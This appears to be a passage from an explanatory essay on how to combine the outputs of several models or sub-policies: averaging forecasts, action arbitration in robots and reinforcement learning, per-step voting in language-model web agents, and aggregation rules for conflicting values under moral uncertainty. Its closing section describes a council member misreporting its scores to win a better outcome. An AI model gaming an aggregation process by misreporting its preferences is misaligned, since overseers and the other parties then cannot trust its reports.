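| Log-odds mean | 61% | 5% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 96% | 28% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 91% | 7% |

The mean usually did at least as well as both members, which is more than the identity guarantees, but it seldom matched the best model in the group. Learned weights did better, partly because they didn't have to add up to one and so could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues learned the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Related parts of the same question could fall into both halves, which may have made the learned weights look better than they are.

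In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of models, with their probabilities combined using learned weights, matched or beat the best model. But the researchers picked these pairs from the test results, so a user would not have known in advance which pair to choose. Larger sets added little, as the count was 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

Averaging a stronger forecast with a weaker one can improve it. On a set of heavily traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.126 for its system and 0.111 for the market price. A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On another set, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and combining them scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

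### Why actions can't be averaged like estimates

Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a fallen branch in the middle of the road. One member recommends steering two metres left, and the other two metres right. Either action would avoid the branch, but averaging them would send the car straight into it.

Averaging is safe for probabilities because squared error is convex, or bowl-shaped. For a convex loss, the loss from the average of two choices is never greater than the average of their losses:

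loss((*a* + *b*)/2) ≤ (loss(*a*) + loss(*b*))/2

For the car, the loss is low on both sides of the branch and high in the middle, so it is not convex in the action. If the loss is 0 for missing the branch and 100 for hitting it, the average loss of the two recommendations is 0, but the loss of their average action is 100.

The average of two safe recommendations can be dangerous if the options between them are dangerous. If one model recommends that a hospital move its patients at 6 p.m., before a storm arrives, and another recommends noon the next day, after it has passed, the mean is 3 a.m., when the storm may be at its worst.

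Taking the median only partly solves the problem. If two members steer left and one steers right, the median is left, which is safe. If two steer left and two steer right, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the car hits the branch again.

Averaging would still be reasonable if the members were estimating how far away the branch is. The council could average these estimates and then choose one action. It could also have the members score the same list of actions, then choose the action with the best total.

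## Combining sub-policies that choose actions

By the 1990s, some mobile robots steered by adding up scores for a list of possible actions. *DAMN: A Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes one such system. Separate programs called behaviours each handle one concern, such as avoiding obstacles, following the road or reaching a destination. Each behaviour gives every steering command a vote between −1 and +1. A program called the arbiter multiplies each vote by the behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each command and sends the command with the highest total to the vehicle.

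Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, between the vehicle and its destination, and two behaviours vote as follows (the votes are invented).

| Command | Obstacle avoidance (weight 0.75) | Goal seeking (weight 0.25) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard left | +0.9 | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Soft left | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.75 |
| Straight on | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.13 |

Soft left wins, although neither behaviour ranks it first. If each had submitted only its top-ranked command, the arbiter could not have found this compromise. Soft left also wins with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Real vehicles running the system reached their goals and avoided obstacles with both pairs of weights.

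The system sets the speed by a different rule. Each behaviour gives the highest speed that meets its constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest of these. Any behaviour can therefore slow the vehicle, and the others can't outvote it.

These votes have no fixed meaning, because the programmer chooses the scale on which a manoeuvre scores +0.8 and the user sets the weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can give the scores a definite unit.

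### When adding up action values is right

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes a state, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action. It receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount factor, γ (gamma), makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

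An action value is the sum of these discounted rewards, so it depends on both the action and the policy the agent follows afterwards. This dependence matters a lot when several sub-policies share one agent.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each sub-policy its own reward. In a delivery robot, for example, one sub-policy might gain reward for delivering parcels and another might lose reward for collisions. Each reports a value, written *Q*, for every action *a* in the current state *s*, and the arbiter takes the action with the largest sum:

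*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Qₙ*(*s*, *a*)

If the agent's total reward is the sum of these separate rewards, its expected total is the sum of the separate expectations. Suppose the parcel sub-policy expects 8 from taking a narrow alley and the collision sub-policy expects −3, so the alley is worth 5. Unlike the jury theorem, this doesn't require independence, but both numbers must describe the same future. If the parcel sub-policy assumes that the robot will drive through the alley quickly while the collision sub-policy assumes that it will drive slowly, the sum doesn't describe a possible future.

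Whether the numbers match depends on how the sub-policies learn. With Sarsa, each sub-policy updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, while with Q-learning it uses the next action that would be best for itself. Russell and Zimdars report that local Sarsa leads to a policy that is optimal for the agent as a whole, but local Q-learning does not.

### Two doors and an agent that waits forever

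An agent stands in a room with two one-way doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 to sub-policy A and 0 to sub-policy B, and the second does the reverse. The agent can also wait. The discount factor is 0.9, and each sub-policy assumes that it will control the agent from the next step on.

| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
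| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A assigns waiting a value of 0.9 because it assumes the agent will take the first door one step later. B assigns the same value because it assumes the agent will take the second door. Either assumption could be correct, but not both. After waiting, the agent is in the same room with the same three totals, so it keeps waiting and never receives any reward.

The agent avoids this mistake if A and B evaluate the policy it actually follows. While the agent keeps waiting, both learn that waiting brings no reward, so the total value of waiting falls to 0 and going through a door looks better. If the agent would take the first door on the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 to A and 0 to B. That total of 0.9 is less than the value of 1 for taking the door now, so the agent should take it now.

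*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form of this example. If the doors give rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the sub-policies' values for waiting add up to γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂), and the agent waits forever whenever this exceeds the larger reward. That happens at any discount factor γ above 0.5 if the rewards are equal, and above 0.75 if they are 3 and 1. More sub-policies make the problem worse: with ten doors, each giving an equal reward to a different sub-policy, the agent waits forever at any discount factor above 0.1.

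Behind this is a simple inequality. The sum of what each sub-policy could get from its own favourite action is at least as large as what they could all get together from any single action:

max *Q*₁ + max *Q*₂ ≥ max (*Q*₁ + *Q*₂)

When the sub-policies disagree about the best action in a state, the left side is larger, so the arbiter overestimates the value of that state. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor when this effect is strong enough that the agent chooses to stay there over any other action.

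An attractor resembles the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the donkey's options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it. In the room with two doors, there is no tie to break, because waiting scores strictly higher than either door. (An agent that sometimes acted at random would eventually stumble through a door, but its scores would still be wrong.)

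Removing the option to wait doesn't always help either. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. A step toward one piece takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, a step toward any fruit totals 2.36, while bumping into the wall leaves the agent where it is and totals 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

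Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if no sub-policy rates any action as worse than losing a turn. This can be the case when each sub-policy handles a separate job in a schedule. Navigation tasks rarely meet the condition, because a step toward one goal is often a step away from another.

### Three assumptions about the future

Laroche and colleagues compare three ways for a sub-policy to predict the agent's later actions. Egocentric planning predicts that the agent will do whatever is best for that sub-policy, as in the two-door example. Agnostic planning predicts that the agent will act at random. Empathic planning predicts what the arbiter will actually choose.

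| Planning method | Total for waiting at the two doors | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egocentric | 1.8 | Waits forever |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | Takes a door |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Takes a door |

Agnostic planning avoids attractors because every sub-policy assumes the same random future, so their values can be added. In the example, each of the three actions has a one-in-three chance at every later step. But an agent that expects to act at random will avoid any place where random actions are dangerous. On a narrow bridge where two of the four moves lead over the edge, a random walker has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three steps. An agent using agnostic planning would therefore judge the bridge deadly, even if it could easily walk straight across.

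Empathic planning is guaranteed to reach the best overall policy if every sub-policy has access to the full state. Requiring full access removes much of the reason for splitting up the task, since this is often done so that each sub-policy can learn from a small part of the state. A sub-policy with access to only its own part can only estimate the arbiter's choice, so the guarantee no longer holds.

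The researchers tested all three methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gains 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 points when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many to learn one by one. But each fruit sub-policy receives only the player's position and whether its own piece of fruit is still there, so it has only 152 states to learn.

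Egocentric planning with γ = 0.9 produced an attractor in the middle of the maze, where the player stayed until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple learner without sub-policies. Agnostic planning did better but gathered fruit near the ghosts inefficiently and rarely finished the maze. Empathic planning came close to the best possible score, even though its sub-policies didn't see the full state.

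Egocentric planning with γ = 0.4 also did very well and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner than empathic planning. Its low discount factor makes distant fruit nearly worthless, so the player heads for the closest fruit, which happens to work well in this maze. Laroche and colleagues prove that a low enough discount factor rules out attractors when the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four moves, the limit is one third. Pac-Boy's ghosts give negative rewards and 0.4 is above the limit, so the proof does not guarantee this success.

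The low discount factor was a weakness when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. At γ = 0.4, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.0001, which even slight noise can hide. At 0.9, it is worth 0.35. Empathic planning did better than egocentric planning with the low discount factor, even when the noise in the empathic planner's rewards had 100 times the variance. These results come from one small game, and the arbiter's choices may be much harder for a sub-policy to predict in a task where its own part of the state reveals less.

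Egocentric values have the advantage of being easy to learn. On a 5 × 5 grid with five pieces of fruit, a perfect player using them does much worse than a perfect player that plans a route to all the fruit. But when the researchers trained neural networks on only 1,000 examples, the networks learned the egocentric values more easily than the values of the full route. When data is limited, egocentric values may therefore be more useful than poorly learned values of the full route.

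### Voting, taking turns and dithering

An arbiter could instead let each sub-policy vote for one action. This loses the strength of their preferences. Suppose two of a car's sub-policies give overtaking a score of 6 and staying in lane a score of 5, while a third expects a crash and gives overtaking −100 and staying 0. The vote favours overtaking by two to one. The sums are −88 for overtaking and 10 for staying. (Adding the scores requires a common unit, which sub-policies that hold different values may lack.)

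At the two doors, though, voting does better than adding egocentric values. A votes for the first door, B votes for the second, and neither votes for waiting, so any way of breaking the tie gets the agent through a door.

But if the doors are at opposite ends of a corridor, each ten steps from the agent, the vote is tied at every step. An agent that tosses a coin each time will wander back and forth and take 100 steps on average to reach a door, instead of ten. This is called dithering. Each step is reasonable as part of one plan, but the agent switches between plans so often that it makes little progress on any of them.

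Mixing policies at random causes the same problem if the arbiter draws a new sub-policy for every step. If it draws one at the start and keeps it, the agent reaches a door in ten steps and is still equally likely to reach each door.

Adding up values that describe the agent's real future also prevents this kind of dithering. After one step toward the first door, that door is nearer and so worth more than the other, which gives the agent a reason to keep going. The votes don't change after that step, because A still votes for one door and B for the other. Noisy values can bring the dithering back when two plans are almost equally good. Rosenblatt's robots reduced a similar problem, swerving, with a behaviour that voted against reversing the direction of the current turn.

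Another solution is to give one sub-policy control for a time. In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), sub-policies compete for control of the robot instead of pooling their scores. In the steering example, if the winner simply took its favourite command, the robot would turn hard left or drive straight on and miss the soft left that suits both behaviours fairly well.

Commitment also makes an agent slow to react. A delivery robot that has given control to its parcel sub-policy until the next delivery might drive past a charger even when its battery is almost empty. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* divides a task into subtasks and runs only one at a time, which made learning much faster in its experiments. After learning, the agent can use the learned values to compute an improved policy that no longer has to follow the hierarchy, so it can choose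 more freely.

### Combining robot policies inside one movement

Some newer robot policies plan a movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them in many small steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines two such policies during this process. At each step, both policies compute a correction to the same draft of the movement, and the program applies a weighted average of the two. Both policies then correct the new draft in the next step.

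This differs from averaging two finished movements because the process favours movements that are plausible under both policies. If each policy can pass a fallen branch on either side, the draft can settle on one side. But if one policy can pass only on the left and the other only on the right, their corrections may still pull the draft into the middle.

Cao and colleagues prove that some weighted average of the corrections has an expected squared error no larger than that of the better policy alone. This follows from the fact that the average can put all the weight on the better policy. The proof doesn't give the best weight, so they try 11 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keep the one with the highest measured success rate. The best weight varies from task to task, even for the same two policies.

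They report consistent gains in three simulated test environments and on real robots. However, a search like this favours the combination, because the highest of 11 measured success rates partly reflects luck and can't be lower than the better policy's own rate in the same trials.

### Voting on each action of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model can also choose among several candidates at every step. It might sample ten possible next actions on a web page, such as clicking a button or typing into a search box, and carry out the most common one. This can help because small errors add up over a long task. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps gets through all of them only 36% of the time if it can't recover from a mistake. With 97% accuracy per step, it would get through all of them 54% of the time.

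*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes this step-by-step selection from running several complete attempts and choosing among the results. It also describes drawing candidates from different agents. The two 2026 studies below sampled all of an agent's candidates from one model, so their methods are closer to self-consistency than to a council of different models.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that a program can check. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, which usually take more steps, and another language model judges the results.

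| Candidates per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting raised success slightly on the first set and lowered it on the second, while 20 candidates used about 20 times as many tokens as one. The results for the second set come from a single run, but success fell each time the number of candidates increased. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes were split among different wordings of the same action, even though a language model was used to group them. At difficult steps, the model may also have produced a wrong action more often than the right one, so that extra votes reinforced the error, as happened when GPT-3.5 checked facts.

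They then had an aggregator model, again gpt-oss-120b, read five candidates and pick one. Success rose from 20.2% to 27.4% on Online-Mind2Web but only from 42.4% to 42.8% on WebArena-Lite. The second gain may have been small partly because the aggregator sometimes overruled nearly unanimous candidates. In one failed task, nine of ten candidates agreed, and the aggregator chose the tenth. Runs without such an override succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for runs with at least one. Overrides may not explain the whole difference, because longer and harder tasks give the aggregator more opportunities to overrule a majority.

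They solve this by following the vote when it is clear and using the aggregator only when it is close. This reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, with fewer tokens than using the aggregator every time. Those figures use the best of several definitions of "close", which the researchers chose after seeing the results. The average over all the definitions they tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still higher than voting alone achieved with any number of candidates.

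Agreement at a single step can also mislead because all the candidates follow from the same history, including anything the agent misread earlier. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied this in software-repair agents that sample 16 candidates per step. They measured similarity by recording which of the model's internal components, called experts, processed each candidate. They then compared pairs of candidates in which one led to a successful repair and the other didn't. The successful candidate agreed more with the rest of the sample in 69% of comparisons when candidates were short, but in only 52% when they were long, which is little better than chance.

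Repetition was a stronger warning sign. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,021 attempts by how closely each action resembled the agent's earlier ones. The least repetitive fifth of attempts succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the most repetitive fifth. Agents may repeat themselves because they are already stuck, so this doesn't prove that repetition causes failure.

Their method therefore uses similarity in two opposite ways. While the agent explores the code, it picks the candidate least like its recent actions. Once at least two candidates propose a change to the code, it gives weight to agreement among them. After four complete attempts, it submits the repair most similar to the other three.

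With the smaller gpt-oss-20b model, the full method solved 50.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 45.4% for picking at random among the results of unguided attempts. That gain combines better actions with a better final choice, so it doesn't show how much the choice of individual actions contributed. On a separate set of 80 hard tasks, guiding the actions raised the share of attempts that produced a repair to submit from 79% to 94%, but many of those repairs may not have worked.

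## Combining sub-policies that hold different values

An agent can add up its sub-policies' action values when all their rewards count toward one total. There is no such total if the sub-policies hold different values, as when one member of the mayor's council scores plans by how well they protect lives and another by how well they protect livelihoods.

| Plan | Safety member | Livelihoods member |
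| --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuate | 10 | 0 |
| Open shelters | 8 | 700 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |

Waiting has the highest total, although the safety member scores it lowest. The livelihoods member dominates the total only because its designer chose a scale that runs to 1,000. Dividing its scores by 1,000 would make evacuation win without changing the member's preferences, including the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores.

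No measurement can show which scale is right. Metres convert into feet because both measure length, but converting safety points into livelihood points requires first deciding how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

The council could rescale each member's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 1. The totals are then 1 for evacuating, 1.5 for shelters and 1 for waiting. Shelters win, although neither member ranks them first. This compromise is reasonable only if going from the worst plan to the best matters as much for lives as for livelihoods, which is itself a value judgement.

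The main rules give the three plans these results, with equal weight for both members:

| Rule | Evacuate | Open shelters | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the raw scores | 10 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Add the scores scaled to 0–1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add the scores scaled by variance | −0.43 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| Multiply the gains over a fallback worth 0 to both | 0 | 5,600 | 0 |
| Take the lower of the two 0–1 scores | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

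### Adding scores when one member has extreme stakes

Much of the theory comes from philosophers who ask how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a member and weight it by her credence, meaning how probable she thinks it is. One rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means picking the option with the largest value of

*C*₁*W*₁ + *C*₂*W*₂ + … + *CₙWₙ*

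where *C* is the credence in a theory and *W* is how good the option is according to that theory. The rule copies the standard advice for uncertain facts, which is to weight each outcome by its probability.

The main attraction of maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it takes account of how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60% is split between three theories that all rule out pork. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she eats the pie, even though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance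 of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, because Kira would enjoy it only a little less and would avoid what the other theories count as serious wrongs.

The rule needs a common scale, and even with one, a theory with extreme stakes can determine the choice despite having little weight, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If the storm scores were in the same unit, waiting would win as soon as the livelihoods member had more than 2.6% of the weight. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under the rule, someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to organise her life around not killing insects.

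Scaling every member to 0–1 prevents this, because no member can then add more to an option than its own weight. But that scale depends only on the best and worst options. Variance normalisation uses all of them, replacing each score with

(*W* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the member's average score and *σ* is the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread. Every member's scores then have the same spread, which is one way of giving all members an equal say. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, devote a chapter to this method, which they call variance voting.

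Both kinds of scaling can let an option that nobody would choose change which option wins. Suppose a fourth plan, opening the floodgates, scores −90 for safety and 0 for livelihoods. On the 0–1 scale, the safety member's scores become 1 for evacuating, 0.98 for shelters and 0.9 for waiting. Adding such a low score has widened the range, so the gap between shelters and waiting shrinks to just 0.08. Waiting now wins by 1.9 to 1.68, and it also wins under variance normalisation.

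### Bargaining and the fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that needs no common scale. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if the members reach no agreement, and picks the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is a member's score for the option and *d* its score for the fallback. Only options that leave no member worse off than the fallback qualify. Multiplying one member's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the winner stays the same.

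The fallback, meaning what the city does if the members disagree, matters a great deal. If it is a coin toss between evacuating and waiting, it is worth 5 on average to the safety member and 500 to the livelihoods member. Shelters improve on both figures, so the members choose them. If the fallback is to wait, the livelihoods member gains nothing from a deal because waiting is already its best outcome, so the city waits. A programmer who sets an agent's default action may therefore settle most of its value conflicts without meaning to.

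Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest, to protect whichever member does worst. Like adding, it needs a common scale, but raw scores distort it in the opposite direction. Suppose a new plan scores 7.5 for safety and 990 for livelihoods. Maximin on raw scores still picks shelters, because their safety score of 8 is higher than 7.5 and the livelihoods scores are too large to affect the result. On the 0–1 scale, the new plan's lowest score is 0.75, so it beats shelters at 0.7. Maximin also ignores how much the other members gain. It would choose an option worth 0.5 to both members over one worth 0.49 to one and 1 to the other.

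#### What vetoes cost

A council could instead require all its members to agree before it changes plan. In the storm case, it would then keep whatever plan it started with. If that plan was to wait, the livelihoods member would veto any change. If it was to evacuate, the safety member would. If the shelters were already open, each member would veto a switch to the other's preferred plan.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that a committee whose members can each veto a change can still be a sensible agent. Nobody can charge it a small fee for each of a series of trades that leaves it back where it started, because each trade must leave no member worse off. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew the argument after a colleague persuaded him that vetoes waste opportunities. In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza and each can veto a swap.

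| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose the two offers are equally common. If both keep their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If both agree in advance to accept these swaps, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both gain, because this is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

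If the offer David dislikes is twice as common as the other, accepting every swap gains him nothing. They can fix this by tossing a coin whenever that offer arrives and accepting it only on heads. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members with vetoes therefore have a reason to sign contracts that turn them into a single agent with one consistent set of preferences. The argument assumes that members can make binding promises and that they agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, they might find no contract that suits them all.

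### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop a suggestion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first made in 2006. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

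The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. If each storm member has 50 of the 100 delegates and they make no deal, the result is a coin toss between evacuating and waiting. Both sides do better by voting for shelters.

A real lottery could pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Since the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they never learn how the decision is actually made.

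This device may protect minorities less than it appears to. Suppose the livelihoods member has 80 delegates and the safety member has 20. The safety delegates could offer to vote for shelters if ten livelihoods delegates join them. Under a real lottery, this deal would raise the average value from 2 to 2.4 for the safety member and from 800 to 910 for the livelihoods member. But waiting still has 70 votes, so it wins, and the safety member gets nothing for its concession. Shelters would win only if more than 30 livelihoods delegates switched.

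The parliament needs no common scale, since the number of delegates depends only on credence. A theory also gains no seats if every decision is catastrophic by its standards. However, as with other majority votes, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the parliament makes decisions one at a time, it can also choose a sequence that is worse by every theory's standards than another available sequence. Debating all future decisions together would prevent this but is impossible in practice.

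### Compromise, consistency and Harsanyi's theorem

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that adding scores misses. Suppose two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third scores (0.45, 0.45). No choice of weights makes the third option win a weighted sum, because one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. Nash's rule with a fallback of zero picks the third option. Defenders of adding can reasonably reply that a coin toss between the extremes is worth 0.5 to each member on average, so both members would prefer it to the compromise.

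In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. The conditions are that the group and every member maximise expected utility, that they all use the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. A council that uses maximin or Nash's product must therefore break one of these conditions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a council that follows it still needs a way to convert one member's scores into another's.

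Harsanyi's theorem assumes that council members agree about the facts. If they disagree about both facts and values, averaging their probabilities and values separately can lead to a decision that every member opposes.

| Member | Chance of a flood | Benefit of having evacuated if it floods | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Average of both | 45% | 4.5 | 2.0 |

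Each member expects evacuation to bring a benefit of 0.8 at a cost of 1, so both recommend staying. The averages give an expected benefit of about 2.0, so the council evacuates even though both members advised against it.

More careful averaging can't solve this in general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove that a group must take its beliefs from a single member if it meets three conditions. Its beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It adopts any belief that all members share. It never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

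One response is to defer less to unanimity. The two members agree about staying, but for incompatible reasons. One thinks a flood would do little harm and the other thinks it won't happen, so the mayor may reasonably doubt that their agreement is worth much. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that a suitable generalisation of Harsanyi's condition leads to weighted averages of the members' values and of their beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update its beliefs consistently on new evidence, which leads to a weighted sum for the values but a geometric average for the beliefs, as in logarithmic pooling.

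### Training agents on trolley problems

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) trained agents to combine two moral theories in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for *X* people, and the agent can throw a switch that sends it toward one bystander instead. Utilitarianism here counts everyone harmed, so throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*. Deontology judges actions by rules and here counts only the harm that the agent causes, so throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

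They compared two ways of voting. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, each program spends votes for or against the possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. Each program learns to spend its votes to get the most reward for its own theory. In variance voting, the agent adds up the theories' action values after variance normalisation, so the programs don't choose their votes. The action values are learned by a method close to Sarsa so that they describe what the agent will do.

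With Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Each of these episodes contained only one important decision, so neither program gained anything by saving votes. In episodes with two trolley problems, where the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs saved some votes if the first was minor.

A second test offered a compromise.

| Theory | Push a large man onto the track | Switch, harming two people | Do nothing |
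| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose the switch, even when the two theories had nearly equal credence. It sometimes did when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they were facing, which suggests that tactical voting against a known opponent was part of the cause. Variance voting chose the switch whenever the credences were fairly close, and more readily as *X* grew. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten did not change variance voting's results, but it strongly affected the choices of an agent maximising expected choiceworthiness.

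Variance voting responded to the stakes because the researchers averaged the variance over many situations. If they had calculated it separately for each decision with two options, the gap between the options would always have been the same, whether *X* was 2 or 10.

It failed when they added an action that causes a disaster, which utilitarianism scored −300 and deontology −10. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but its presence often changed the agent's choice from throwing the switch to doing nothing. In a rough calculation that treats each episode as a single decision, with equal credences and *X* between 1 and 10, the agent should throw the switch once *X* exceeds about 6. With the disaster available and the variances recalculated, *X* would have to exceed about 32. Nash voting was unaffected.

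Ecoffet and Lehman also considered choosing at random which theory controls each action. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet, an agent that draws a new theory at every step has a 63% chance of shutting it down within 1,000 steps.

These tests show how the rules behave, but they provide little evidence of how well such agents would act outside a grid. The researchers set the moral scores by hand and ran each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable in training.

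### Ranking policies by volume

Rankings don't depend on the scale of any member's scores, so a council could have its members rank whole policies and then add up the points each policy earns from its ranks. Even a small task has far too many policies to list, but *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) presents a way to rank them without doing so.

They describe each policy by its occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. A robot with one state and three actions might spend 50% of its time on the first action, 30% on the second and 20% on the third. Each possible policy is a point, and together these points form a shape with flat sides (a triangle in this case). A policy's rank for a member is the share of all policies, measured by volume within this shape, that are no better for that member. Multiplying a member's rewards by ten doesn't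 change the rank.

Familiar voting rules can then use the ranks. The Borda count picks the policy with the largest sum of ranks, while the max-quantile rule picks the one whose lowest rank is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of members, some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every member. In the hardest cases, each member objects to a different action. With three such members and three actions, spending a third of the time on each action gives each member a rank of 4/9, or 44%, and no policy can give all three a higher rank.

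They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and uses its own scale to penalize problems there. The table shows how unequally the agents fared, measured by the Gini index, where 0 means all did equally well.

| Rule | Five agents, one warehouse each | Ten agents, random sets of warehouses |
| --- | --- | --- |
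| Largest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Maximin on rewards | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count on ranks | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The ranks clearly helped, but the baseline, a sum of raw rewards, was easy to beat. The researchers drew the agents' penalty scales at random, which distorts such a sum. They then judged the outcomes after scaling each agent's reward to 0–1, but did not test the obvious alternatives of summing those scaled rewards or using variance normalisation.

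Volume also depends on how the programmer lists the actions, which is another form of the problem of duplicate options. Suppose one member favors turning a robot left and another favors turning it right. Under max-quantile, the robot turns left half the time. If the programmer lists two equivalent ways of turning right, policies that mostly turn right take up more of the volume, and the robot turns left only 29% of the time.

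The method handled 243 states, six actions and ten agents without difficulty. Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of states, actions or agents. That probably rules out a council of language models for now, since nobody can list all the states of a conversation.

### When members gain by misreporting

All of these rules rely on the members' reports, and a member with its own aim can often get a better outcome by misreporting. Suppose the council adds scores on the 0–1 scale, with 55% of the weight on the safety member. Honest scores give evacuating 0.55, shelters 0.755 and waiting 0.45, so shelters win. If the safety member reports 0 for shelters instead of 8, their total drops to 0.315 and evacuation wins. The safety member then gets an outcome it values at 10 instead of one it values at 8. If both members exaggerate like this, the compromise option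 loses and the member with more weight gets its first choice, as happened under Nash voting.

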